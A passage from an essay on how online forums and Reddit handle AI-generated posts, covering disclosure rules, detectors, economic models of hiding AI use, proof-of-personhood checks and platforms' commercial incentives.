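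Moderators could not see how many minutes anyone had spent, but they could see style, and the rules also barred the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators admit that this clause amounted to a ban on AI text, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones. One commenter pointed out that writers could easily get around the clause by telling the generator to avoid its usual style.

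The rules that replaced it in 2026 depend on who composed the words. Generated text has to go in a block whose header names the model, even if a person has revised it. So does a person's draft that a generator has substantially rewritten. Lightly edited text, code, and research done with AI that the author writes up in their own words need no block. When authors asked where light editing ends, a moderator drew the line somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs.

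These rules rest on TsviBT's argument about testimony, but they depend only on its premise that the words are not the poster's own. An AI agent may help write a post, but the main author must be a person with an existing account who vouches for it. An agent may post alone only if it has little-known information that it believes would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

LessWrong enforces much of its policy with a detector. It had been automatically rejecting new users' posts that scored above a threshold, and in 2026 it extended this to established users and lowered the threshold. Whether a post is allowed therefore depends in practice on the detector as well as on the written definitions, as Neel Nanda found. Authors who are unsure can ask a moderator before publishing, which one moderator conceded was "a bit of a pain".

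Blocks work well for a post that quotes a chatbot's answer, but they are awkward when a person and a generator have both worked on the same sentences. People who write this way bear most of the burden. Some commenters wanted separate labels for different degrees of help. Another suggested marking the human-written parts instead, which would feel less like a punishment. A moderator replied that finer distinctions would make the system harder for everyone to understand.

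The moderators disagree about what a block should convey. One tried to make the blocks unobtrusive, to show that including generated text is perfectly acceptable. Another wanted them to look like quotations, so that nobody skimming would mistake them for the body of the post. Nanda expected to treat any block as having a "high probability of slop". If most readers do the same, authors have a good reason not to put their text in one.

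### Automatic labels on the EA Forum

The EA Forum originally relied on authors to declare generated text at the top of a post. This failed in two ways. Some authors declared uses that didn't count, such as research or copy-editing, and one member complained about having to read past these notes at the start of many posts. Other authors began low-effort generated posts by claiming that they had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. Such a claim may be worse than no declaration, because it encourages readers to treat the post as testimony.

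On 3 July 2026 the EA Forum began using Pangram's detector to label new posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Other new posts get no label. The moderators had already been using Pangram privately to decide whether posts needed a disclosure, and they call it "remarkably accurate". But they couldn't be certain who wrote those posts, so their assessment is weaker evidence than a test on texts of known origin. To allow for mistakes, they use broad categories and set the thresholds so that some posts with a little generated text get no label.

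Authors can save a draft, see its label within seconds, and dispute the label with the moderators. The preview means that honest writers don't first discover a label after publishing. It also lets someone who wants to hide AI use reword a draft until the label disappears.

The moderators call their approach "liberal", meaning they discourage generated text but let readers decide. They rejected a ban because some writers find generators very helpful and some readers don't mind the result. They also rejected relying on votes alone, because readers can spend time on a generated post that looks worth reading before they find it has only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. The policy doesn't depend on any one view of authorship, because members who come for human company can skip labelled posts, while those who care only about the text can ignore the labels.

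Automatic labels require almost no work from authors, but they measure only wording. The moderators recommend some heavy uses of AI, such as talking an idea through and then converting it back and forth between bullet points and an essay until it is good. The finished post could get the same label as one generated from an outline and never edited. A written disclosure would at least let whoever wrote the reworked post explain the difference.

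### What careful checking costs AskHistorians

AskHistorians, a subreddit where experts answer questions about history, depends on moderators who know the subject. Reddit's voting favours whatever appears first, so the moderators remove short or shallow answers to leave room for an expert who is still writing. They remove generated answers for the same reason, since these arrive even faster. Their policy draws on the testimony view and on ordinary concern for accuracy. One moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that fake citations made generated answers look well researched and could undermine people's trust in the community. Another saw nothing wrong with a historian writing an answer in German and having ChatGPT translate it, because the intellectual contribution is still the historian's.

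A moderator has to read all of a suspicious answer to judge it, which takes far longer than generating it did. Expert moderators may notice an error or a tone unlike the forum's usual answers, but human-written answers can have either. Moderators can also question the author. One r/changemyview moderator who didn't trust detectors said, "We always try to talk to the user." These conversations take still more of a volunteer's time.

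Gilbert, who moderates AskHistorians, writes that the team used to evaluate expertise and now has to "evaluate humanity" as well. Members increasingly accuse one another of using AI. The accused are often people learning English or people with disabilities, and one was a famous historian who had taken part for years. The moderators remove public accusations, but they have also banned real people whom they mistook for bots. Although there is an appeals system, Gilbert has seen wrongly flagged people withdraw from the community.

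### When hiding AI use pays

If readers rate text lower when it carries an AI label, authors have an incentive to avoid the label. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models when that incentive is strong enough to make people hide their AI use. The economic model is about paid creators on platforms such as YouTube, but forum authors face a similar choice if they value readers' attention the way those creators value income.

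In the model, an author can work by hand, use AI openly or use it secretly. Work done by hand has a quality of 1. AI work has a quality of *v*, which can be higher or lower, and takes less effort. Readers who know that AI produced something value it at only a fraction *f* of its quality. This fraction varies evenly between 0 and 1 across authors, because some audiences mind much more than others. A detector is right with probability *β*. An author whom it catches hiding AI use keeps only a fraction *k* of what the label would have left, and pays a penalty *p*. The author's expected reward, before counting effort, is:

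- *fv* for using AI openly
- *β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v* for using AI secretly

Suppose a post written by hand brings its author 100 points' worth of attention. A generated post is just as good and saves effort worth 40 points. The detector is right 60% of the time, and getting caught costs the author a fifth of the attention that a labelled post would have had. (These last two values come from Wu and colleagues' own illustrations. The others are invented.) Authors then divide as follows:

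| | Detector only, no duty to disclose | Duty to disclose, no penalty | Duty to disclose, penalty of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write by hand | 33% | 42% | 60% |
| Use AI and disclose it | 0% | 23% | 40% |
| Use AI without disclosing it | 67% | 35% | 0% |

With no duty to disclose, the only authors who write by hand are those whose readers most dislike AI. When disclosure is required but there is no penalty, some authors disclose, but just over a third hide their AI use. Their readers dislike AI too much for these authors to gain from disclosing, but not enough to make writing by hand worth the effort when there is a 40% chance of escaping detection. A penalty of 15 points is enough to stop them from hiding it. About half go back to writing by hand, and the rest disclose.

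More accurate detection has the same effect as a larger penalty. In this example, once the detector is correct about 77% of the time, nobody gains by hiding, even if the platform adds no penalty of its own.

Mandatory disclosure can benefit a platform while hurting its authors. The platform earns money from attention and gains nothing when authors save effort. In the example, a disclosure duty with a 15-point penalty raises the average post's attention from about 87 points to 92, because more authors write by hand for the readers who care most. Authors are about 5 points worse off on average because they save less effort. Wu and colleagues find that creators as a group always lose from mandatory disclosure, and that platforms gain only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate.

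When AI work is very good, labels make readers undervalue it, and a more accurate detector only labels more of it. If generated posts in the example were twice as good as handwritten ones, nobody would write by hand. The platform's best penalty would be zero, about 77% of authors would hide their AI use, and the platform would do better with no disclosure rule. This conclusion assumes that attention is all a platform should care about. A support forum whose members want human company would fail them if nobody wrote by hand, however much attention its posts got.

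The model also relies on the overly optimistic assumption that anyone the detector wrongly flags can always clear their name without any difficulty, which is not what Gilbert has seen at AskHistorians.

On the other hand, the model probably exaggerates how much readers dislike AI. In it, a label removes half of a work's value on average, whereas Raj and colleagues found that ratings of creative writing fell by only 6.2%. With a detector that is right 60% of the time and no penalty, hiding beats disclosure only if a label would remove more than 23% of a post's value, so a 6% loss wouldn't be enough. But if moderators caught only one generated comment in ten, the same formula gives a threshold of just over 2%, and a 6% loss would be enough. Ratings may also understate what authors stand to lose. One EA Forum member probably wouldn't read a post if a generator had written half the words, so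 for that reader a label removes all of the post's value.

Authors have responded to labels roughly as the model predicts. Nanda said that if he'd had to label his posts as generated, he would have broken the policy or published them on a personal blog. r/CryptoCurrency at first allowed partly generated posts if authors disclosed the AI use. Many didn't, post quality fell, and the community decided to ban AI use. People who use only a little AI may have the most reason not to disclose it, if readers penalise a collaboration as heavily as they did in Raj and colleagues' last experiment.

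### Whether a rule works when people can break it

Rules that rely on honest disclosure seem to disadvantage the people who follow them. One LessWrong member puts a paragraph in a block that labels it as generated, and readers skip it. Another asks the generator for a casual style and edits the result until it passes the detector, and readers give it their full attention. A commenter asked why LessWrong's policy mattered if the moderators didn't trust users to follow it.

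Labels could even help a member who posts generated text without disclosing it, if readers assume that anything without a label is human-written. The evidence for this is thin. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of news labels in which unlabelled misinformation gained no extra credibility, but forum readers may respond differently.

Defenders of such rules can reply that most people aren't trying to deceive anyone and will follow a rule once they know about it. The grammar-checker users dang came across are a good example. Suppose 100 of a forum's 1,000 daily comments are generated, and 70 of those come from people who would write their own if they knew others minded. Telling them would cut the generated share from 10% to 3%, even if the forum had no way to detect generated comments.

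The interviews by Lloyd and colleagues offer some support for this. Seven of the fifteen moderators said generated posts had become less common after their communities made rules. One at AskHistorians thought people were using AI "a little bit less" now that they knew others didn't want it. Nobody verified these reports, and the interviews date from the summer of 2023. Moderators would also see a decline if people had become better at disguising generated text.

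When a rule against generated text works, accusations become less reliable. If the share of generated text falls from 10% to 3%, the accusations made by the illustrative reader in the earlier table go from being right about 18% of the time to about 6%. A forum whose rule is working therefore has more reason to remove accusations from its threads, as AskHistorians does.

The reply is more convincing for a ban than for self-disclosure. An honest member who follows a ban gives up a tool, but readers still treat their writing as they would anyone else's. With self-disclosure, honest members lose readers each time they label a post, while others avoid that loss by staying quiet, so the norm is hard to sustain. The EA Forum's automatic labels partly solve this, because authors who would have hidden their AI use now get the same label as those who would have admitted it, unless they make the effort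 to fool the detector.

Bans have drawbacks even when people obey them. Lloyd and colleagues cite a study in which a ban on generative AI reduced the number and quality of questions and answers on Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow. That loss is serious where people want correct answers, but probably less so where they want each other's company. A carers' forum could reasonably accept fewer replies in exchange for confidence that a person wrote them, while a programming forum might prefer labels to a ban.

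Rules cannot influence an account that no person is watching. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive thought that rules might stop some ordinary users, if they read them, but added that "Bots obviously don't read rules." When bots using ChatGPT attacked AskHistorians, its moderators had to ask Reddit's staff to deal with them.

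## Checking that users are people, and what platforms gain from it

When a moderator bans a bot, its operator can get another account within minutes. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found sellers advertising new Reddit accounts for $0.093 each in November 2026, and accounts registered in 2022 for $0.555. Platforms can make accounts harder to replace by asking for proof of personhood.

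### How proof of personhood works

Most schemes involve a person, a platform and an issuer, which is the organisation that checks the person. The issuer may be a government, a company or the platform itself. A scheme designed to protect privacy works roughly like this:

1. The person shows the issuer some evidence, such as a passport or a scan of their eyes.
2. The issuer checks that nobody has already enrolled with the same evidence. It then puts a signed credential on the person's phone, which also holds a secret number.
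3. When the platform asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.
4. The phone combines its secret number with the platform's name to make a code. The same person always gets the same code on that platform, but a different one everywhere else.
5. The platform stores the code. If the code turns up again, the platform can refuse a second account, or keep out someone it has banned.

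The platform learns that the issuer has approved this person and whether they already have an account, but not their name. Two platforms can't compare codes to find shared members. The issuer may know the person's name, but it doesn't need to know which sites they join.

A limit of one account per person would prevent people from using a throwaway account to ask a question they are ashamed of. A platform could instead allow each person three codes that it couldn't link to one another. A spammer would then get three accounts instead of thousands, though a ban would remove only one of them.

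Not every check works this way, and some prove much less:

| Check | What it proves | Can it hold one person to one account? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Someone presented a genuine document | Yes, if the checker remembers documents | The checker learns who the person is |
| Iris scan (World ID) | Someone enrolled with eyes not seen before | Yes | People must trust a company with a body scan |
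| Device check (Face ID, passkey) | Somebody unlocked a device | No | One phone can approve many accounts |
| Payment | Somebody paid | No, but each account costs money | The fee deters poor people more than businesses |
| Invitation | A member vouched for the newcomer | Only if members are careful | People without contacts can't join |

World ID comes from Tools for Humanity, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and turns their pattern into a code, which the system compares with the codes of everyone already enrolled. Face ID compares a face only with the one stored on that phone, so it can't tell whether the same face has approved fifty other accounts.

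Moderators can use invitations to hold members responsible for the people they invite. If a newcomer turns out to be a spammer, moderators can check who invited them and who else that member invited. But a member who invites someone they have met only online may be vouching for a bot.

Checks that limit how many accounts a person can open make bans more expensive to evade. Suppose a spammer's accounts each last for 50 comments before a ban. At $0.093 an account, replacing them costs about a fifth of a cent per comment. If each new account needed an unused personhood credential, and people rented theirs out for $20, the cost would be 40 cents per comment. A spammer who earns a cent per comment would lose money. The cost might not stop a company promoting an expensive product, since one seller that Novaknown found charges $15 for a single post from an established account.

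Limiting accounts doesn't show who wrote a post, since a verified member can still paste in generated text or let an AI agent use the account. Asking for a fingerprint before every post would make unattended posting harder, but it would annoy members, and they could still use their fingerprints to post generated drafts. Readers might also trust a generated post more if it came from a verified account.

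The checks do more for votes than for comments, because readers can examine a comment's words, but a vote is useful only if it comes from a separate person. Digg, a link-sharing site founded in 2004, depended on such votes. Its founder, Kevin Rose, and Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it back and opened a new version to the public in January 2026. In March the company shut it down and laid off much of its staff. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that bots had found the site within hours. Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts, but still couldn't be confident that its votes and comments were real. Mezzell also said it was hard to draw people away from communities they already belonged to, so the site might have struggled even without bots.

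### When Reddit asks for proof

According to Administrata, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in 2025, after the Zurich experiment, that the company would use outside services to check that users were human. On 25 March 2026 he published the rules in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Reddit labels permitted automated accounts "[App]", continues to remove spam, and requires some account holders to show that they are human.

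According to Techyes' *Reddit human verification bots crackdown*, Reddit asks users to prove they are human only when an account's behaviour suggests automation, such as posting unusually fast. Huffman expected such cases to be "rare". An account that fails may face restrictions.

When Reddit asks a suspicious account to prove that a person is behind it, a wrongly suspected member can touch a phone and carry on. Reddit can therefore act on weaker suspicions than it could if the penalty were a ban. However, because Reddit asks only suspicious accounts, a careful operator whose bot posts at a human pace may never have to prove anything.

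Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit began with Face ID and passkeys, which let people sign in by unlocking a device, and was still considering World ID. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* (2026) quotes an interview in which Huffman said Face ID and Touch ID show "there's a person there" or get you "pretty far". They don't show that each account belongs to a different person, so Reddit's first methods do little to stop someone from running a hundred accounts on one phone.

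Reddit prefers to use outside checkers to protect users' privacy. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports Huffman's promise that no system would reveal a user's identity to Reddit, or a Reddit username to the checker. Government ID is the method Reddit least wants to use, but age-verification laws may require it in the UK, Australia and some US states, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026).

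Reddit's site-wide rules don't prohibit writing posts with AI, although many subreddits do. Huffman has called AI writing annoying but part of how people will communicate, and says the company focuses on having a live person behind each account. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would therefore have passed, because each had a researcher behind it. This seems right for a device check, since the researchers could have unlocked a phone whenever Reddit asked. An iris scan would have been a bigger obstacle, because the team would have needed a different person for every account. Neither check would have revealed that one account's persona, a male survivor of statutory rape, was invented.

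Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reported in July that Reddit was also using AI to filter out stealth marketing, in which brands plant posts so that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini will mention their products. This can work because OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have deals to draw on Reddit's forums. Filtering out stealth marketing is different from filtering out machine-written text, because marketers may write their spam by hand and sincere customers may use a generator.

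Accounts are still cheap despite these measures. Reddit was removing about 100,000 a day in March, according to a figure cited by Novaknown, and replacing that many at the advertised price would cost $9,300. The low price in November suggests that the March rules hadn't made accounts scarce. But an advertisement doesn't show how long an account survives or whether the seller delivers it.

### What Reddit earns from human conversation

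Huffman told investors on a call in July that Reddit is "the antidote to an automated web" (Reddit, 2026). He argued that authentic conversation becomes more valuable as the internet fills with synthetic content, and that people trust "real people who have nothing to gain from you purchasing a product". If Reddit's business depends on offering authentic conversation, fake users threaten it.

The size of that threat depends on who pays the platform. *3. Revenue* (Reddit, 2026), a note from the company's annual report, gives Reddit's revenue figures to 2025, and *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) gives those for the third quarter of 2026.

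| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $789m | $1,185m | $2,062m | $847m |
| Other revenue, including content licences | $15m | $115m | $140m | $48m |
| Other revenue as a share of the total | 2% | 9% | 6% | 5% |

Companies that license Reddit's posts need posts written by people. An AI developer that wants to know how people talk about back pain gains little from text that another model wrote, and training on such text can make a model worse. Some of these customers will soon have to decide whether to keep paying. At the end of 2025, Reddit's long-term contracts, mostly content licences, guaranteed it another $118.9 million in 2026 but only $24.8 million in 2027. Reddit therefore has good reason to show buyers that people still write its posts.

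Advertisers, who provide about 95% of Reddit's revenue, need human readers. An advertisement for running shoes is worth as much beside a generated post as beside one a person wrote, as long as someone who might buy shoes sees it. Advertisers benefit from human authorship only indirectly, if people would stop visiting once they suspected that machines wrote the posts. Losing those visitors could eventually matter a great deal to Reddit, but that depends on readers noticing generated posts, and most can't tell whether a person wrote a comment.

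Selling human conversation therefore gives Reddit a strong reason to remove floods of obvious spam, which readers notice and which waste advertisers' money. It gives the company less reason to remove a fluent generated comment posted from a person's account. Reddit's rules follow this pattern. Its March announcement even described its conversations as "always real (or at least, really creative writing)", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*.

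Reddit appears willing to give up some traffic to keep machines out. In October it said it planned to require a login to read the site, partly to limit automated traffic and scraping (copying posts in bulk), according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Daily users had stalled at about 130 million, and the company had warned that the number could fall by a low double-digit percentage in the last quarter of 2026 if visits from search engines kept declining.

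But Reddit earns relatively little from the visitors it could lose. Rijo reports that people who log in and use the app bring in more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. A login wall also protects licensing income, because a company that can copy posts for free has less reason to pay for them. The plan is better evidence that Reddit wants to control access to its conversations than evidence that it will check who wrote them.

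### Rewards that don't depend on who wrote a post

Platforms that rank posts by clicks, votes or viewing time reward a generated post as much as one written by a person that gets the same response. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, points out that labeling AI content doesn't necessarily change this. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated material, but says disclosure doesn't limit a video's audience or earnings. Spotify says it won't rank music lower for responsibly disclosing AI use.

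Cao also says that checking the source of a work is worthwhile only if the chance of telling human from generated work, multiplied by what is at stake, is at least the cost of checking. If a moderator would succeed half the time, and replacing a generated comment with a human one were worth 4 cents to the platform, a check would be worth at most 2 cents. That wouldn't pay for a minute of anyone's time.

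Volunteers do much of the checking on Reddit, so the company avoids most of the cost. They do it because they care about their communities, and Fortune (2026) notes that they have little incentive to put Reddit's commercial aims first. A historian on AskHistorians may therefore spend twenty minutes checking a comment that Reddit would have no financial reason to examine. This helps readers as long as the volunteers are willing to continue.

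In *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, Zhang and Zhang (2025) model a platform that earns money from both good and bad content and chooses how strictly to moderate and how prominently to show each kind. Stricter moderation costs money and removes bad content that brings in revenue, so the platform may moderate less than is best for society. This conclusion is almost inevitable because their profit formula has no direct term for readers who leave when a site fills with rubbish. A platform that expects to lose those readers has more reason to moderate than the formula implies.

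How soon readers would leave matters because generated posts can make a site look busier within a month, while lost trust may take years to show in its financial results. Bots can also inflate growth figures if the platform mistakes them for users. Reddit aims to reach a billion daily users, and a check at sign-up would slow that growth by turning away some real people along with the bots. Since the second quarter of 2026, Reddit has not reported how many of its daily users are logged in, so outsiders have less information about the people most likely to post. None of this shows that Reddit counts bots as people, and advertisers would have good reason to object if it did, since bots don't buy what they sell.

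### When it pays to reward human work

A platform could pay people for writing, but it would need to avoid paying for generated text. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) proposes a method that needs no detector. In its economic model, a creator can make something by hand, which takes effort and matches the creator's taste, or use a generator, which takes no effort but produces a random item from its usual range.

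Consumers engage only with items close to their taste. If a share *p* of consumers have a certain taste and a share *q* of items suit it, those items produce engagement worth *p*<sup>*α*</sup>*q*<sup>1−*α*</sup>, where *α* is between 0 and 1. The platform keeps a fraction *γ* of this value. The creator of each item gets (1 − *γ*)(*p*/*q*)<sup>*α*</sup>, which is higher when fewer items serve the same taste.

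The platform earns most when the mix of items matches the mix of tastes. A generator disrupts this match by making too much of some things and too little of others. Chaimanowong proposes a fixed bonus for every item whose earnings pass a threshold. Someone who writes by hand for a neglected audience can expect to earn the bonus, while someone using the generator earns it only if the random item happens to suit that audience.

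Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Half the readers of a gardening site want advice for mild climates and half for harsh ones, but the generator writes about mild climates nine times out of ten. The site keeps 80% of the value, *α* is 0.5, and writing by hand is just too much effort for anyone to bother. If the posts matched readers' interests perfectly, the site would earn $1 million a year. When everyone uses the generator, it earns $894,400.

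Suppose a bonus persuades one writer in nine to write by hand about harsh climates. Such posts rise from 10% to 20% of the total, and the site's income rises to $948,700. The bonuses cost $35,500, leaving the site $18,800 better off, even though about 44% of the bonus money goes to generated posts that happen to be about harsh climates, which the site can't tell from handwritten ones.

If writing by hand took a third more effort, the same improvement would need $60,500 in bonuses. The site would be $6,200 worse off than if it had done nothing, and no other bonus would break even. Bonuses would also fail to break even in this example if the site kept 40% of the value instead of 80%. Writers would then depend more on their own earnings, which fall as others start writing for the same readers, and the bonus would have to cover that drop.

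In this model, a platform gains from rewarding human work when generators leave a valuable audience poorly served and people can serve it without too much effort. Even a platform whose readers care only about the text then has a reason to pay people. That reason disappears if the generator's range matches readers' tastes, because the site would then earn its full $1 million with nobody writing by hand. The model also assumes that people can't steer a generator without significant effort, though a gardener could just ask it for advice about cold winters.

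The bonus rewards any post that gets engagement, whether or not it is real testimony. If a generator invented a gardener in northern Norway and readers enjoyed the story, the site would pay for it. Someone could also buy the engagement. Novaknown found upvotes on sale for 2 cents each. If twenty votes were enough to earn the bonus, they would cost 40 cents, and any bonus much larger than that would attract cheats. A site that pays writers without using a detector therefore still needs a way to check that the voters are people.

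Payment can attract generated work even when a person judges the results. Cao describes cURL, a widely used open-source program whose maintainers offered money for reports of security flaws. In 2025 about 20% of the reports were AI-generated and only about 5% of all reports were valid, so the lead maintainer considered ending the payments. The maintainers could use Chaimanowong's threshold to avoid paying for reports that nobody found useful, but someone would still have to read them.

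### Who will keep writing

Platforms can protect or reward human writing only if people continue to post. On Stack Overflow, the number of new questions per month fell from 108,563 to 25,566 in about two years, according to a count cited by Pang and colleagues. The count compares a November with a December, when many programmers are on holiday, but that can't explain so large a fall.

ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for Stack Overflow's decline. Pang and colleagues cite a study by Burtch and colleagues, which found that the site's daily visits fell by 12% and its questions by more than 10% after ChatGPT's release. Reddit's developer communities, where people have stronger social ties, held up better. The Stack Overflow estimates are much smaller than the site's total decline. Text generators have improved since the study, which could explain much of the rest, but other events may also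 have contributed.

Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike in 2023 over its rules on AI content, and in 2024 some members protested against its partnership with OpenAI. The site also discourages duplicate questions, so the larger its archive gets, the fewer new questions there are to ask. Question-and-answer sites could fail before ChatGPT existed, as Yahoo Answers did in 2021. Pang and colleagues also treat the layoff of 28% of staff at Stack Overflow's parent company in October 2023 as evidence of a decline that began before AI. But ChatGPT had been out for almost a year by then, so the layoffs don't show whether AI came before the decline.

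A site can get fewer questions without getting worse. If people now ask a chatbot how to sort a list, those who answer questions on Stack Overflow can spend their time on harder problems. Pang and colleagues cite research in which casual users' questions became more novel after ChatGPT's release. But easy questions also gave new members something they could answer and a way to earn a reputation before trying harder ones, so a site that loses those questions may have fewer experts in ten years.

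Licensing members' posts to AI companies gives a platform a reason to value human writers, but it may also make members less willing to write and drive some of them away. People answer strangers partly because they expect others to do the same for them, and a licensing deal can make their answers look like unpaid work for an AI company. Novaknown points out that the people who wrote Reddit's posts receive none of the licensing money. Pang and colleagues similarly warn that platforms trying to steady their income may speed up their own decline by breaking this sense of give and take.

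Pang and colleagues suspect that people who contribute more want stricter rules and labels, or no AI at all, while people who mostly read would rather let content compete on quality. A platform that follows the majority of its users could therefore adopt rules that please readers but lose its most active contributors.

### What members give up

In a post that Engadget quotes, Ohanian, the Reddit co-founder who also invested in Digg, said something had to be done about bots but he didn't know "how to sell face-scanning to redditors". Many people use Reddit because nobody there knows who they are. A well-designed verification scheme can hide a member's name from both the platform and other readers, but the member has to believe that it does. Someone asking how to leave a violent husband may not want to rely on it, even if the cryptography is sound.

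Some of the risk is real, because an issuer that stores passports or face scans is a target for thieves, and a court could order it to hand over its records. If iris scans leak, people can't replace them as they would a password. Deleting the evidence after enrolment reduces this danger, but users usually have to trust that the issuer has done it.

Other people would fail the check or be unable to take it. A refugee may have no valid passport, an older person may have no recent phone, and the nearest Orb may be in another country. A $5 fee that a marketer can easily pay might be someone else's food money for the day. The people excluded are often those who most need free advice from strangers, and nobody in the discussion would notice their absence, since members see only posts from people who got in.

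Reddit checks only suspicious accounts, so most people avoid these drawbacks. The people who do get checked are members whose behaviour resembles a bot's, such as someone who uses software to post because of a disability. A quick device check is a small nuisance for them, but a demand for government ID could make them leave.

Communities can also do without verification technology by staying small and closed. In a group of 60 carers who have met on video calls, everyone knows whose father has dementia and who works nights. Newcomers join through a member who knows them. A member could still paste in a generated message of sympathy, but the others would have a good chance of noticing that it didn't sound like her, and they could ask her about it.

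A group like this gives up most of its possible readers. Search engines can't show its posts to outsiders, and its members can draw only on each other's experience. Sixty carers may include nobody whose parent has a rare form of dementia, while a public forum with 100,000 members probably has several. A woman whose mother was diagnosed this morning, and who doesn't yet know any other carers, has nobody to invite her.
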